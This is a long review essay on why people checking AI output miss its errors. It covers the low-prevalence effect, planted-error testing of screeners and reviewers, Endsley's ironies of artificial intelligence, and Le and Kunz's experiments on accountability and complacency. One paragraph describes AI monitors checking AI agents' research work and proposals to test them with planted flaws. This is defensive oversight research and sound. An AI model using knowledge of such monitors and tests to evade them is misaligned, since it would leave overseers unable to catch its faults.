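*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of around 50% and one between 1% and 30%. The results support the idea that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than becoming less able to see it. The threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The direction of the threshold shift is hard to doubt, but its size is probably an overestimate, since smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

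People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Much of this work relies on a theory with a second threshold, for how long someone searches before deciding that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. For a claims handler, the first threshold determines how odd a detail has to be before they query it, and the second determines how much of the file they read. Only a change in the second means they are paying less attention. Some misses are simply slips, in which someone who has pressed "nothing there" fifty times in a row presses it again before thinking. People can often correct these slips if they get the chance, so adding an "undo" button to an approval screen might recover some errors with very little effort.

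Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers (radiologists and airport screeners). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast screening, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. The miss rate was much higher in the daily work, at about 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A special session differs from a working day in other ways, such as fewer interruptions, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. The study is still among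 the best evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory, because the cases were the same in both settings and the readers were experts.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each case whether they were right makes the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants got feedback. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the reverse and broaden their idea of the rare category as examples of it become less common. By analogy, a reviewer whose AI system has stopped making serious mistakes might start flagging trivial matters such as punctuation.

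Service workers seldom learn straight away whether a decision they approved was right, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in real jobs. The mammography result makes this less reassuring for employers, because radiologists don't find out after each scan whether they were right either.

Most of these experiments also used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, but some errors are far rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed data from a mobile phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. The detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase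 in an item's frequency added about the same amount to its detection rate.

How often each kind of item appears therefore matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that up to about one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. The same goes for AI errors. A system that gets 1% of claims wrong may misread a date in most of those cases but confuse two policyholders with the same name only once in 10,000 claims. Wickens calls such failures "black swans" because a typical user will never have seen one.

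### Planting errors to keep people looking

Airports deal with the problem by adding fake targets. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who reports it learns immediately that it was fake. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). It is meant to improve detection, but airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

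Airports can easily measure how many fake threats their screeners find, but real bombs are so rare that it is much harder to measure whether the fakes help screeners find them. The best evidence comes from the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets on students. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of 250 real trials, for which the students got no feedback. Adding 50 planted trials, each containing a T and followed by feedback, raised the share of real Ts that students found. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

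In another experiment, 160 students searched for both T and O, and the researchers varied which letter they planted. Students got better at finding a letter the more often it appeared in the planted trials, but when every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. In a third experiment, students found 75.6% of the real targets with planted trials and 68.0% without, although they inspected no more items per display. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look first at items that resembled the letter they were used to finding. A last experiment indicated that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

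In threat image projection, the fakes therefore have to look like real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the software sometimes leaves visual flaws or puts a threat in an implausible place. A screener could become very good at spotting those flaws instead of real threats. Similarly, planting misspelt names in AI reports will train reviewers to spot that kind of error. To help them notice missing chargers, the employer would have to plant reports with a charger removed, and would need new examples whenever an update changed the kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

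There are two further reasons for caution. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that those bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had partly become more willing to report a target. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their students raised so few false alarms that a modest change would have been hard to see. Second, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted cases may still be useful, since the comparison was with another safeguard, but a hospital that already has two readers may gain little by adding them.

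Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to reduce the effect, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at and making them wait before they could answer. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but it did not close the gap between rare and common targets. Le and Kunz's idea of monitoring accountability may have the same limit, because workers who expect to justify their checking could check everything more carefully and still miss rare faults more often than common ones.

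Adding a second reviewer has had mixed results. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested larger groups of people who label images to train AI systems. The researchers combined each group's judgements, but groups, like individuals, missed more targets when targets were rare. Groups mostly did better than individuals, but not when 10% of images were targets, where individuals in one experiment missed more than half of them. The arithmetic of voting explains this, because if each person independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote of seven misses 61%. If either of two such people can flag a case, they would together miss only 30%, but every false alarm that either raises would also get through.

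An employer who plants errors to measure a catch rate also changes it. In the hypothetical month with equal stakes, planting 50 faulty reports among the 1,000 raises the proportion of faulty reports from 1% to almost 6%, and the best threshold falls from 99 to 16.5. A representative who can't tell planted errors from real ones, and who adjusts perfectly to the new threshold, would catch about 71% of both, compared with 49% before. They would also flag about seven sound reports instead of one. The 71% is accurate while the planting continues, but it would badly overstate how well the representative checks in a month without it. Evans and colleagues inserted their cases slowly to avoid this effect because they wanted an accurate measurement, whereas airports want the higher catch rate that planting produces.

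When errors are planted slowly, it takes a long time to measure any one worker's detection rate, because a handful of errors is too few for a reliable estimate. A representative who catches 16 out of 20 planted errors scores 80%, with a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points either way. With 100 planted errors, the margin is still about eight points.

AI companies could use such tests because AI monitors now do most of the checking of AI agents' research work there and pass suspected problems to human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in that work and publishing the share that both the monitors and the people miss. It also proposes publishing the time from the agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a fix. As of November 2026, nobody had published results from such a test of the human reviewers.

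## Endsley's account of why AI makes oversight harder

Twelve years before Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work that automation leaves for people in industrial process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

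Taking over requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong already. But operators who only watch get no practice. Bainbridge notes that physical skills deteriorate without use and that rarely used knowledge is hard to retrieve. Operators of the automated plants of the time had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

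Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An "I have reviewed this decision" box on a claims form has the same weakness.

When a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than people do, the person checking it has no better judgement to compare it with. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". That is too strong for the refund example, where the representative can see from the customer's message alone that the charger is missing. The description fits better when software predicts which claims are fraudulent, because the clerk cannot look up the answer in the file.

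### The automation conundrum

Endsley later condensed decades of research into what she called the automation conundrum. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, states that as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its overseers become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Complacency, excessive trust and boredom all contribute, and they get worse as the automation improves. A system can become more automated by, for example, automating more functions, running for longer or carrying out longer sequences of tasks.

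As the refund example showed, a weaker human check does not necessarily leave customers worse off, because the AI may also make fewer errors. Endsley nevertheless predicts that the conundrum will undermine performance and safety in many applications. This would happen only if errors fell too slowly to make up for the weaker check, or if the remaining errors were very serious. Errors are more likely to be that serious in an aircraft than at a refund desk.

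### AI that is "not that intelligent"

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) added five ironies to Bainbridge's. Its evidence comes mostly from aviation, driving and military systems, and partly from research on chatbots and biased algorithms. The article includes no study of service workers checking an AI's decisions.

Endsley's first irony is that AI is still not that intelligent, so people have to make up for what it lacks. Endsley argues that systems that learn patterns from data have no model of cause and effect, so they cope badly with situations unlike those in their training. Her evidence includes early ChatGPT's tendency to invent information and a statement on its website that it had no common sense or reasoning.

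This was a fair description of the models of early 2023, but it is now out of date. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) point to AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. But models are still inconsistent. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

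Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so a claims system built on these models would not necessarily get 14% of claims wrong. People working without tools attempted one question in each group and got about 91% right, so the best models were not generally worse than people.

The pattern of a model's errors is more useful to an overseer than its score. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because errors were concentrated in particular questions, some of which a model got wrong every time. A reviewer could in principle learn to watch for recurring errors like these.

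Even intelligent AI therefore still needs human checking, because a model that reasons better than the clerk can miscount the items in a photograph. Bainbridge's objection has meanwhile become stronger, since there are now more decisions that the system can make better than the checker.

### Systems that people cannot predict

Endsley's second irony is that people understand AI less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. People predict what a system will do from a mental model, their working idea of how it behaves. Machine learning produces no plain set of rules for users to learn, so they must build their mental model from experience. Endsley cites research by Druce and colleagues in which people formed highly inaccurate models of AI systems and resisted correction. Even an accurate model can become outdated when the system changes.

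Kelly and colleagues' 2026 results support this irony. The kinds of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A claims clerk who carefully checks the AI's reasoning about the policy but skips its count of damaged chairs may therefore be checking the wrong part.

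Seeing one error also does little to help people predict the next. When one of the 12 best models failed within a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one. A clerk who sees the AI misread a receipt therefore learns little about how it will handle a similar one.

AI systems now often change because a supplier updates the model. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Such an update may well reduce errors, but it can also suddenly make a reviewer's knowledge of the old model's weaknesses obsolete.

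However, someone can check an AI's output without understanding the AI. A representative who compares every report with the customer's message doesn't need to know why the system leaves things out. A mental model of the system matters more when the representative has time to check only some cases and has to guess which ones are likely to contain errors.

### Losing the habit of compensating

The third irony is the most relevant to declining attention. Endsley argues that the more capable AI becomes, the worse people get at adapting their behaviour to make up for its faults.

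People can work safely with an unreliable system if they watch it more closely when they expect it to struggle. They can also act cautiously and look for more information when they feel unsure of the situation. According to Endsley, automation lowers their situation awareness without their noticing, so they have no reason to do either. In the refund case, the AI's report looks complete even though it omits the charger, so the representative feels no doubt and does not open the customer's message.

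Endsley's main evidence is a 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very weak correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and objective measures of it. One explanation is that people don't know what information they are missing. Another is that low awareness often has no bad consequences, so people don't learn from it. A representative who approves a report without reading it and hears no complaint may conclude that they didn't need to read it.

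Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, also conclude that self-ratings have low validity, partly because they reflect confidence and workload. This adds little independent support, because all the evidence on the validity of self-ratings in the 14 reviews they examined came from a single meta-analysis, Endsley's own. People also give these ratings after a task is over, so the studies show that they judge their awareness badly in hindsight, whereas the third irony requires that they fail to notice a lapse while it is happening.

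Even with an accurate measure of awareness, an employer would not know how many errors someone will catch. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

Endsley also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Endsley sees a contradiction because many drivers seemed to know about effects that would reduce their awareness, yet believed that it had improved.

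In the original study, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 drivers and counted how many mentioned each theme. Better awareness came up in 47 interviews and complacency in 46, but they did not report how many drivers mentioned both. Possibly none did, since the two counts total only 93, so the study does not show that individual drivers contradicted themselves. It also did not test the drivers' awareness. Both reports could even be true of the same driver, as Endsley acknowledges, because a driver who no longer has to steer may look around more at some times and stop paying attention at others.

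The interviews' comparison of two systems is better evidence for the third irony. Most of the drivers had both Autopilot, designed for highways, and Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished system that also drove on city streets. Drivers relaxed as Autopilot proved reliable, and one reported travelling 44 miles without looking up. They watched Beta much more closely because it made frequent mistakes. One driver estimated giving Beta "200% attention" and Autopilot 80% of normal attention.

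This comparison also separates two parts of the automation conundrum, reliability and the amount of automation. Beta automated more of the driving than Autopilot but was less reliable, and drivers watched it more closely. For these drivers, reliability seems to have mattered more than the amount of automation. However, city streets demand more attention than highways, and Tesla had explicitly warned Beta users not to become complacent, so these factors may explain some of the difference.

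The interviews fit less well with Endsley's explanation that people don't realise their awareness is low. Some drivers attached weights to the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand on it. They knew they were not supervising the car as Tesla required. Their behaviour is closer to what Le and Kunz call AI complacency. Better information about their own awareness might help people who lapse without noticing, but would do little for drivers like these.

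Improvements in AI are no reason to expect this problem to go away. Beta's mistakes kept reminding drivers to pay attention, and a more reliable system gives fewer reminders. Whether paying less attention is a mistake still depends on the stakes, as Moray and Inagaki argued.

### Hidden faults and fluent answers

Endsley's fourth irony is that more intelligent AI is more obscure, which makes it harder for people to identify its limits and biases and decide when to use it. Training data can introduce a bias that even the developers don't know about, and the employees who use the system know less than the developers. Endsley points to widely reported racial and gender bias in hiring and facial recognition systems. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, an interview with Endsley, describes an easily spotted bias in an image generator that often shows a man when asked for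 a doctor. Endsley expects such faults to be harder to recognise in more advanced systems.

People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for information that supports it, so they do not provide an independent check. Suppose an AI gets 100 out of 10,000 claims wrong, and a clerk working alone gets 5% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on five claims. But if the clerk sees the AI's answers first and accepts 80% of its mistakes, both will be wrong on 80 claims.

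*Humanity's First Exam* shows that AI systems can share faults that are hard to anticipate, although it did not test for social bias. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. If an insurer used a second AI to check the first, both could therefore make the same mistake. In 8% of wrong answers, models answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail or a false premise. A claim that looks routine except for one unusual clause might cause the same kind of error.

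The fifth irony is that natural language makes it harder to judge whether an AI is trustworthy. People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. A chatbot can combine accurate and inaccurate material in one confident paragraph without showing any of these cues. Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80% of 100 topics known for misinformation. The test asked an early model about known falsehoods, so it is weak evidence of how often current systems are wrong.

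AI models still express unwarranted confidence, though how often depends on the supplier. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to label the wrong answers, and it labelled 39% of the failed cases from Anthropic's models as expressing doubt or offering alternative answers, compared with 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. The figures were 26%, 10% and 6% when a second AI model did the labelling. Without similar labels for correct answers, it is unclear whether an expression of doubt is a useful warning. Even if it is, a reviewer who opens only the cases in which the AI expresses doubt would miss most of these errors.

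### Endsley's remedies

Endsley's proposals address different parts of the catch rate. Transparency should mainly raise *d*, the chance that a worker who examines a case spots an error in it. Endsley wants systems to show what information they have, how they interpret it, how confident they are and whether they can handle the current situation. This differs from a detailed explanation of how a model works, which tends to help developers more than users. A busy worker may also not have time to read one. In the refund case, the display should include the customer's original message, because an AI that overlooked the charger could also omit it from a list of the facts it considered.

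For meaningful control, Endsley asks that people be able to understand what a system is doing and correct it in time. Authority to correct a decision raises *c*, the chance that a spotted error is corrected. Endsley also wants AI to recognise when a case is beyond its abilities and ask for help. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that models do not yet do this reliably, since they declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong.

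To retain their skills, workers need practice at the task itself as well as training on the AI, with refreshers when the system changes. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand briefly each shift. A claims clerk could similarly decide ten of the day's forty claims without a recommendation. This would keep the clerk in practice, but the insurer would lose about a quarter of the time it hoped to save.

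Endsley proposes testing people and AI together under realistic conditions before deployment, and again whenever the AI changes. An insurer that tests only its software learns the error rate, *e*, but not how many of those errors its clerks will catch. How much testing is worthwhile depends on the harm an error can do. In the Norwegian interview, Endsley contrasts failures in safety-critical industries with an unwanted film recommendation, which people can live with. An error in a small refund is closer to the unwanted recommendation, while an error in a reply to a patient about dosage is closer to a safety-critical failure.

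Endsley concedes that transparency has an important limit, because people who rely on an AI and direct their attention elsewhere may not notice a problem even when the display shows it clearly. Endsley is thinking mainly of driving and flying, where a problem can develop while someone looks away. A clerk can review a claims file later, but even the best display doesn't help if the clerk never opens the file. Transparency can raise *d* and still leave *a*, the chance of examining the case, close to zero.

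Endsley recommends keeping people engaged by giving them a meaningful part of the work, and the 2017 guidelines recommend using automation only where necessary. That advice is hard to follow when a company bought the system to handle more cases than its staff can read. For operations that are too fast or too numerous to manage by hand, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) does not expect a person on the loop to step in before an error occurs, though the person may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. At a retailer that pays thousands of refunds an hour, that person would check a sample of completed refunds to find and stop recurring faults, instead of trying to catch each wrong payment as it goes out.

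## Six experiments on service workers who check AI output

Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants to study why employees leave AI output unchecked. The experiments are the most direct test so far in service work. Participants played employees who had to approve or reject material from an AI. Le and Kunz had added mistakes to the material.

Kunz and Le argue that employees neglect checking mainly because nobody will ask them to justify how they checked. They put this most strongly in a blog article for other service researchers, where they ask, "if no one is watching, why bother double-checking?" and say the primary cause of AI complacency is a lack of accountability for monitoring, not overconfidence in AI or a lack of technical skill.

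Endsley describes people who lose awareness without noticing, whereas Le and Kunz describe employees who make a "conscious (or semi-conscious) decision" to put supervision below more pressing work. A representative who has made that decision needs a reason to check the AI's output, such as a manager who may ask how they knew a report was complete.

Most people know that AI makes mistakes, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% considered its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said that they check its output at least some of the time. But "some of the time" could mean one answer in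 fifty, and people may overstate how often they check.

### Four posts for a clothing shop

In Study 1A, 200 online participants imagined that they worked for a marketing agency. Their client, a local clothing shop called Funky Style, wanted four social media posts that mentioned its opening hours, click-and-collect service and free shipping on orders over $50. Participants read these details, then reviewed four posts from an AI. The first two were accurate. The third said the shop was open 24/7, although it closed at 5 p.m. from Monday to Saturday and at 3 p.m. on Sunday. The fourth offered free shipping on every order.

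Before the review, one group read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to their manager and justify their decisions before anything went to the client. The other group read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that the posts could go out without a manager's review.

Le and Kunz also measured how accountable and how complacent participants felt. Participants who felt one point less accountable scored 0.30 points higher on complacency. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 1.75 and of accepting the false shipping offer by about 1.6. Complacency made no significant difference to whether participants accepted the accurate posts, which suggests that complacent participants were not simply more inclined to approve any post.

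The two sets of instructions differed in more than accountability. The agency told one group to check thoroughly and the other to do only a basic check, so someone in the second group who skimmed the posts was arguably following instructions. If complacency means checking less than some norm requires, that person may not have been complacent, because the agency had lowered the norm. However, comparing a post with three facts is itself a very basic check.

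### Refunds, rosters and a broken television

The other five studies used the same approach with different tasks. The table's third column gives the difference in average felt accountability between the two groups, and the last column gives the rise in complacency for each one-point decrease in felt accountability. All six figures in the last column are statistically significant.

| Study | The AI's output and its mistake | Difference in felt accountability | Rise in complacency |
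|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Social media posts with false opening hours and shipping terms | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Summary of customer reviews with invented praise for the colour options | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Car dealer's email that extended an online-only offer to the showroom | 2.76 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Refund report that left out the missing charger | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Clinic schedule that left out a break the doctor had asked for | 2.38 | 0.14 |
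| 5 | Warranty letter that blamed the customer's power supply for a fault that might lie in the television | 0.82 | 0.32 |

Only Study 1B recruited people from the relevant trade. Its 160 participants all worked in retail, and about a quarter had done so for more than ten years. Their experience made no significant difference to their complacency.

Study 3 tested the effect of workload in the refund case. Some participants read a detailed five-step refund procedure and others a simplified one. Some also read that they had several urgent tasks waiting. Neither procedural complexity nor workload raised complacency by itself. When both were high, complacency rose by 0.37 for each point less accountable participants felt. In the other three combinations, the rise was between zero and 0.14 and was not significant.

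Le and Kunz conclude that pressure makes weak accountability more harmful. The pattern is a little odd, however, because the effect disappeared for people with a heavy workload and a simple procedure. If being busy takes attention away from checking, that group should have shown some effect. Participants also only read that they were busy, whereas those in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulation had other tasks to do.

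In Study 4, participants scheduled appointments at a clinic. Some read that they depended on their team and that errors could disrupt everyone's work, while others read that they worked alone and that errors would have little impact. In the team version, each extra point of complacency was associated with a 0.21-point drop in willingness to oversee the AI's output. In the solo version, the association was not significant. Le and Kunz suggest that people in teams expect someone else to catch the mistake. If so, that expectation outweighed the warning that errors could disrupt everyone's work.

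Le and Kunz measured willingness to oversee, which is a stated attitude, and do not report how many people in Studies 3 and 4 approved the faulty report or schedule. An older experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured errors directly. It compared 48 students working alone on a simulated flight task with 48 pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and participants knew that their other instruments were always right. Adding a second person did not significantly change either kind of error, even though both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. On average, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events. Two people watching independently, each with that miss rate, would together have missed about 10%. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems during the task, so divided attention may explain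 the result as much as people leaving the job to each other.

### Feeling accountable and being held accountable

Le and Kunz randomly assigned participants to instructions, but the predictor in their regressions is how accountable each participant felt, which the instructions only partly determined. A conscientious person may feel accountable and check carefully whatever the instructions are, so accountability and complacency could be correlated even if the instructions had no effect. Random assignment normally lets researchers separate cause from correlation, but these regressions don't support Le and Kunz's defense of their design as a causally identified test of accountability.

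This is a serious problem in Study 1A, where the instructions account for only about 4% of the variation in felt accountability. The rest comes from differences between people who read the same instructions, and random assignment cannot show what caused those differences.

Study 2 is much better in this respect, because its instructions account for about 46% of the variation. The regression slope is a weighted average of the slope between the two groups and the slope among people within each group, with these shares as the weights:

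0.29 = 0.46 × (slope between groups) + 0.54 × (slope within groups).

If the instructions had no effect on complacency, the slope between groups would be zero, and the slope within groups would have to be about 0.54. In Study 1A, where nearly all the variation was within groups, the slope was only about 0.30, so the instructions probably made people less complacent in Study 2. Comparing the two groups' complacency scores directly would be more convincing, but Le and Kunz do not report that comparison.

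It is less clear whether the instructions helped anyone catch an error. In Studies 1A, 1B and 2, felt accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted false output. Accountability could still have worked entirely by reducing complacency, but then people who felt accountable should have accepted fewer errors overall. Le and Kunz report neither this overall effect nor the share of each group that accepted the false output.

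For the false shipping offer, feeling less accountable raised acceptance by 0.14 (in log-odds) through complacency, but the direct estimate was −0.28. The direct estimate is too uncertain to show that feeling less accountable reduced acceptance, but it leaves open whether people who felt less accountable accepted the offer more often overall.

The effect through complacency is also modest. Suppose that half of the people who expect to justify their checking would accept a false output. By Le and Kunz's estimates, the weaker instructions would raise that share to about 57% in Study 2 and 52% in Study 1A. Requiring workers to justify their checking might be worthwhile for a reduction of seven percentage points, but they would still accept most of the false outputs they accepted before.

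### Whether people overrate the AI

In Study 2, Le and Kunz measured over-reliance as well as complacency. People who felt less accountable were more complacent but did not rate the AI's expertise significantly higher, which supports distinguishing complacency from over-reliance. Low accountability raised acceptance by 0.10 through complacency and by 0.01 through over-reliance. The 95% interval for the difference between these effects runs from −0.003 to 0.21. Because it includes zero, the study does not establish that the effect through complacency is larger.

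The argument has a bigger gap. Study 2 tested whether low accountability leads to errors through over-reliance, but over-reliance could cause plenty of errors even if it had nothing to do with accountability. In the same study, each extra point of over-reliance multiplied the odds of accepting the false email by about 1.3, compared with 1.4 for complacency. The over-reliance figure fell just short of statistical significance, but the two are too close to call one the main cause and dismiss the other.

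Even if complacency and over-reliance are distinct, the six studies do not show that accountability influences errors more than over-reliance does, and the later ones give further reasons to doubt it. In Study 4, felt accountability alone explained 4% of the variation in complacency, and adding over-reliance raised the figure to 15%. In Study 5 the increase was smaller, from 10% to 14%. Among the retail workers in Study 1B, those who felt readier to use AI were no more complacent than the rest, but each extra point of readiness doubled their odds of accepting the false report.

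The experiments also do not show that the neglect was deliberate. Le and Kunz treat accepting a faulty post without thorough verification as a sign that the participant deliberately skipped the check. But a participant could read all three of the client's details, read "free shipping" in the post, and fail to notice that the post left out the $50 minimum. Endsley and Kiris's participants likewise knew the data but did not see what it meant. To distinguish deliberate neglect from an unintentional miss, a researcher could record whether participants went back to the client's details before approving the post.

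### Judging the result or the procedure

Study 5 tested what an employer should hold people accountable for. Participants handled a warranty claim for a television. A diagnostic report suggested a defect in the set's internal power unit, and the warranty covered manufacturing defects. The AI's letter instead attributed the fault to the electricity supply in the customer's home. Some participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its review procedure. Others read that it would judge them on the result, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests.

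Complacency predicted a tendency to make commission errors only among participants whom the company judged on procedure. For them, each extra point of complacency raised the error score by 0.43 points. The relationship was not significant for those judged on results (−0.09) or for both groups together (0.20). Le and Kunz think people who have followed the prescribed steps mistake this for having checked the AI's output.

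Kunz and Le recommend monitoring accountability, in which employees expect someone to ask what they reviewed and why they approved it. In the same article, they warn against accountability for procedure. The two recommendations can fit together if the question is specific enough, even though both kinds of accountability concern how people did their checking. A representative who ticked five boxes without reading the diagnostic report could answer "Did you follow the procedure?" but not "How do you know the fault was in the customer's house?"

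Judging people on results is hard. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused may give up without complaining, so the result looks fine to the company. And if "the company's interests" means paying out less on warranties, the AI's incorrect letter would count as a good result.

### Accountability in the cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of automation in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to announce events and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in both situations. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than Le and Kunz's regressions, because the researchers assigned who was accountable and for what.

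However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors partly to participants' belief that the aid had better judgement than they did. Skitka's NASA report also supports this explanation, over-reliance, which Kunz and Le play down. Among 39 students with an automated aid, those who felt that it let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but so did those who believed that it made them more accurate (0.59).

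In contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots were trained on computerised aircraft and did work similar to that of an airline cockpit crew.

Pilots who reported an inner sense of accountability double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA paper on students and commercial pilots, reports the same link.

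Le and Kunz's regressions have the same difficulty, except that here the researchers did compare the assigned groups and found no difference. Perhaps professional pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. Experienced claims handlers might be similar, in which case a new accountability rule from their employer would change their work little.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found the reverse in a small experiment. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Evidently, researchers who rely on ratings of felt accountability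 can miss an effect on behaviour as well as infer one that isn't there.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding students accountable eliminated that difference. People using an aid that is wrong 40% of the time are constantly reminded to check it, so the result may not carry over to a claims system that is wrong 1% of the time.

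Le and Kunz's instructions combined an order to check thoroughly with a duty to justify decisions, and Skitka's experiment with pairs helps separate their effects. Skitka told some students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed some the word "Verify" with each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. If an order to check has so little effect by itself, the duty to justify may account for most of the effect in Le and Kunz's studies.

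One kind of training did help. Students who learned about the tendency to over-rely on automated aids, and how to avoid it, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This is only a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, because the students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as before.

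The timing and audience of accountability probably matter too. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know their audience. A claims clerk generally knows the audience, and if it is a manager who cares mostly about the length of the queue, the clerk can prepare to justify working quickly.

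### From one sitting to a working year

Le and Kunz acknowledge that most of their participants were playing a role and that online scenarios cannot fully reproduce professional behaviour. They point out that the retail workers in Study 1B produced similar results and that participants in every study rated the scenarios as realistic, with averages between 5.5 and 6 out of 7. They also concede that the tasks were simple and that system design and social norms could influence decisions when the stakes are high. They call for field experiments with companies.

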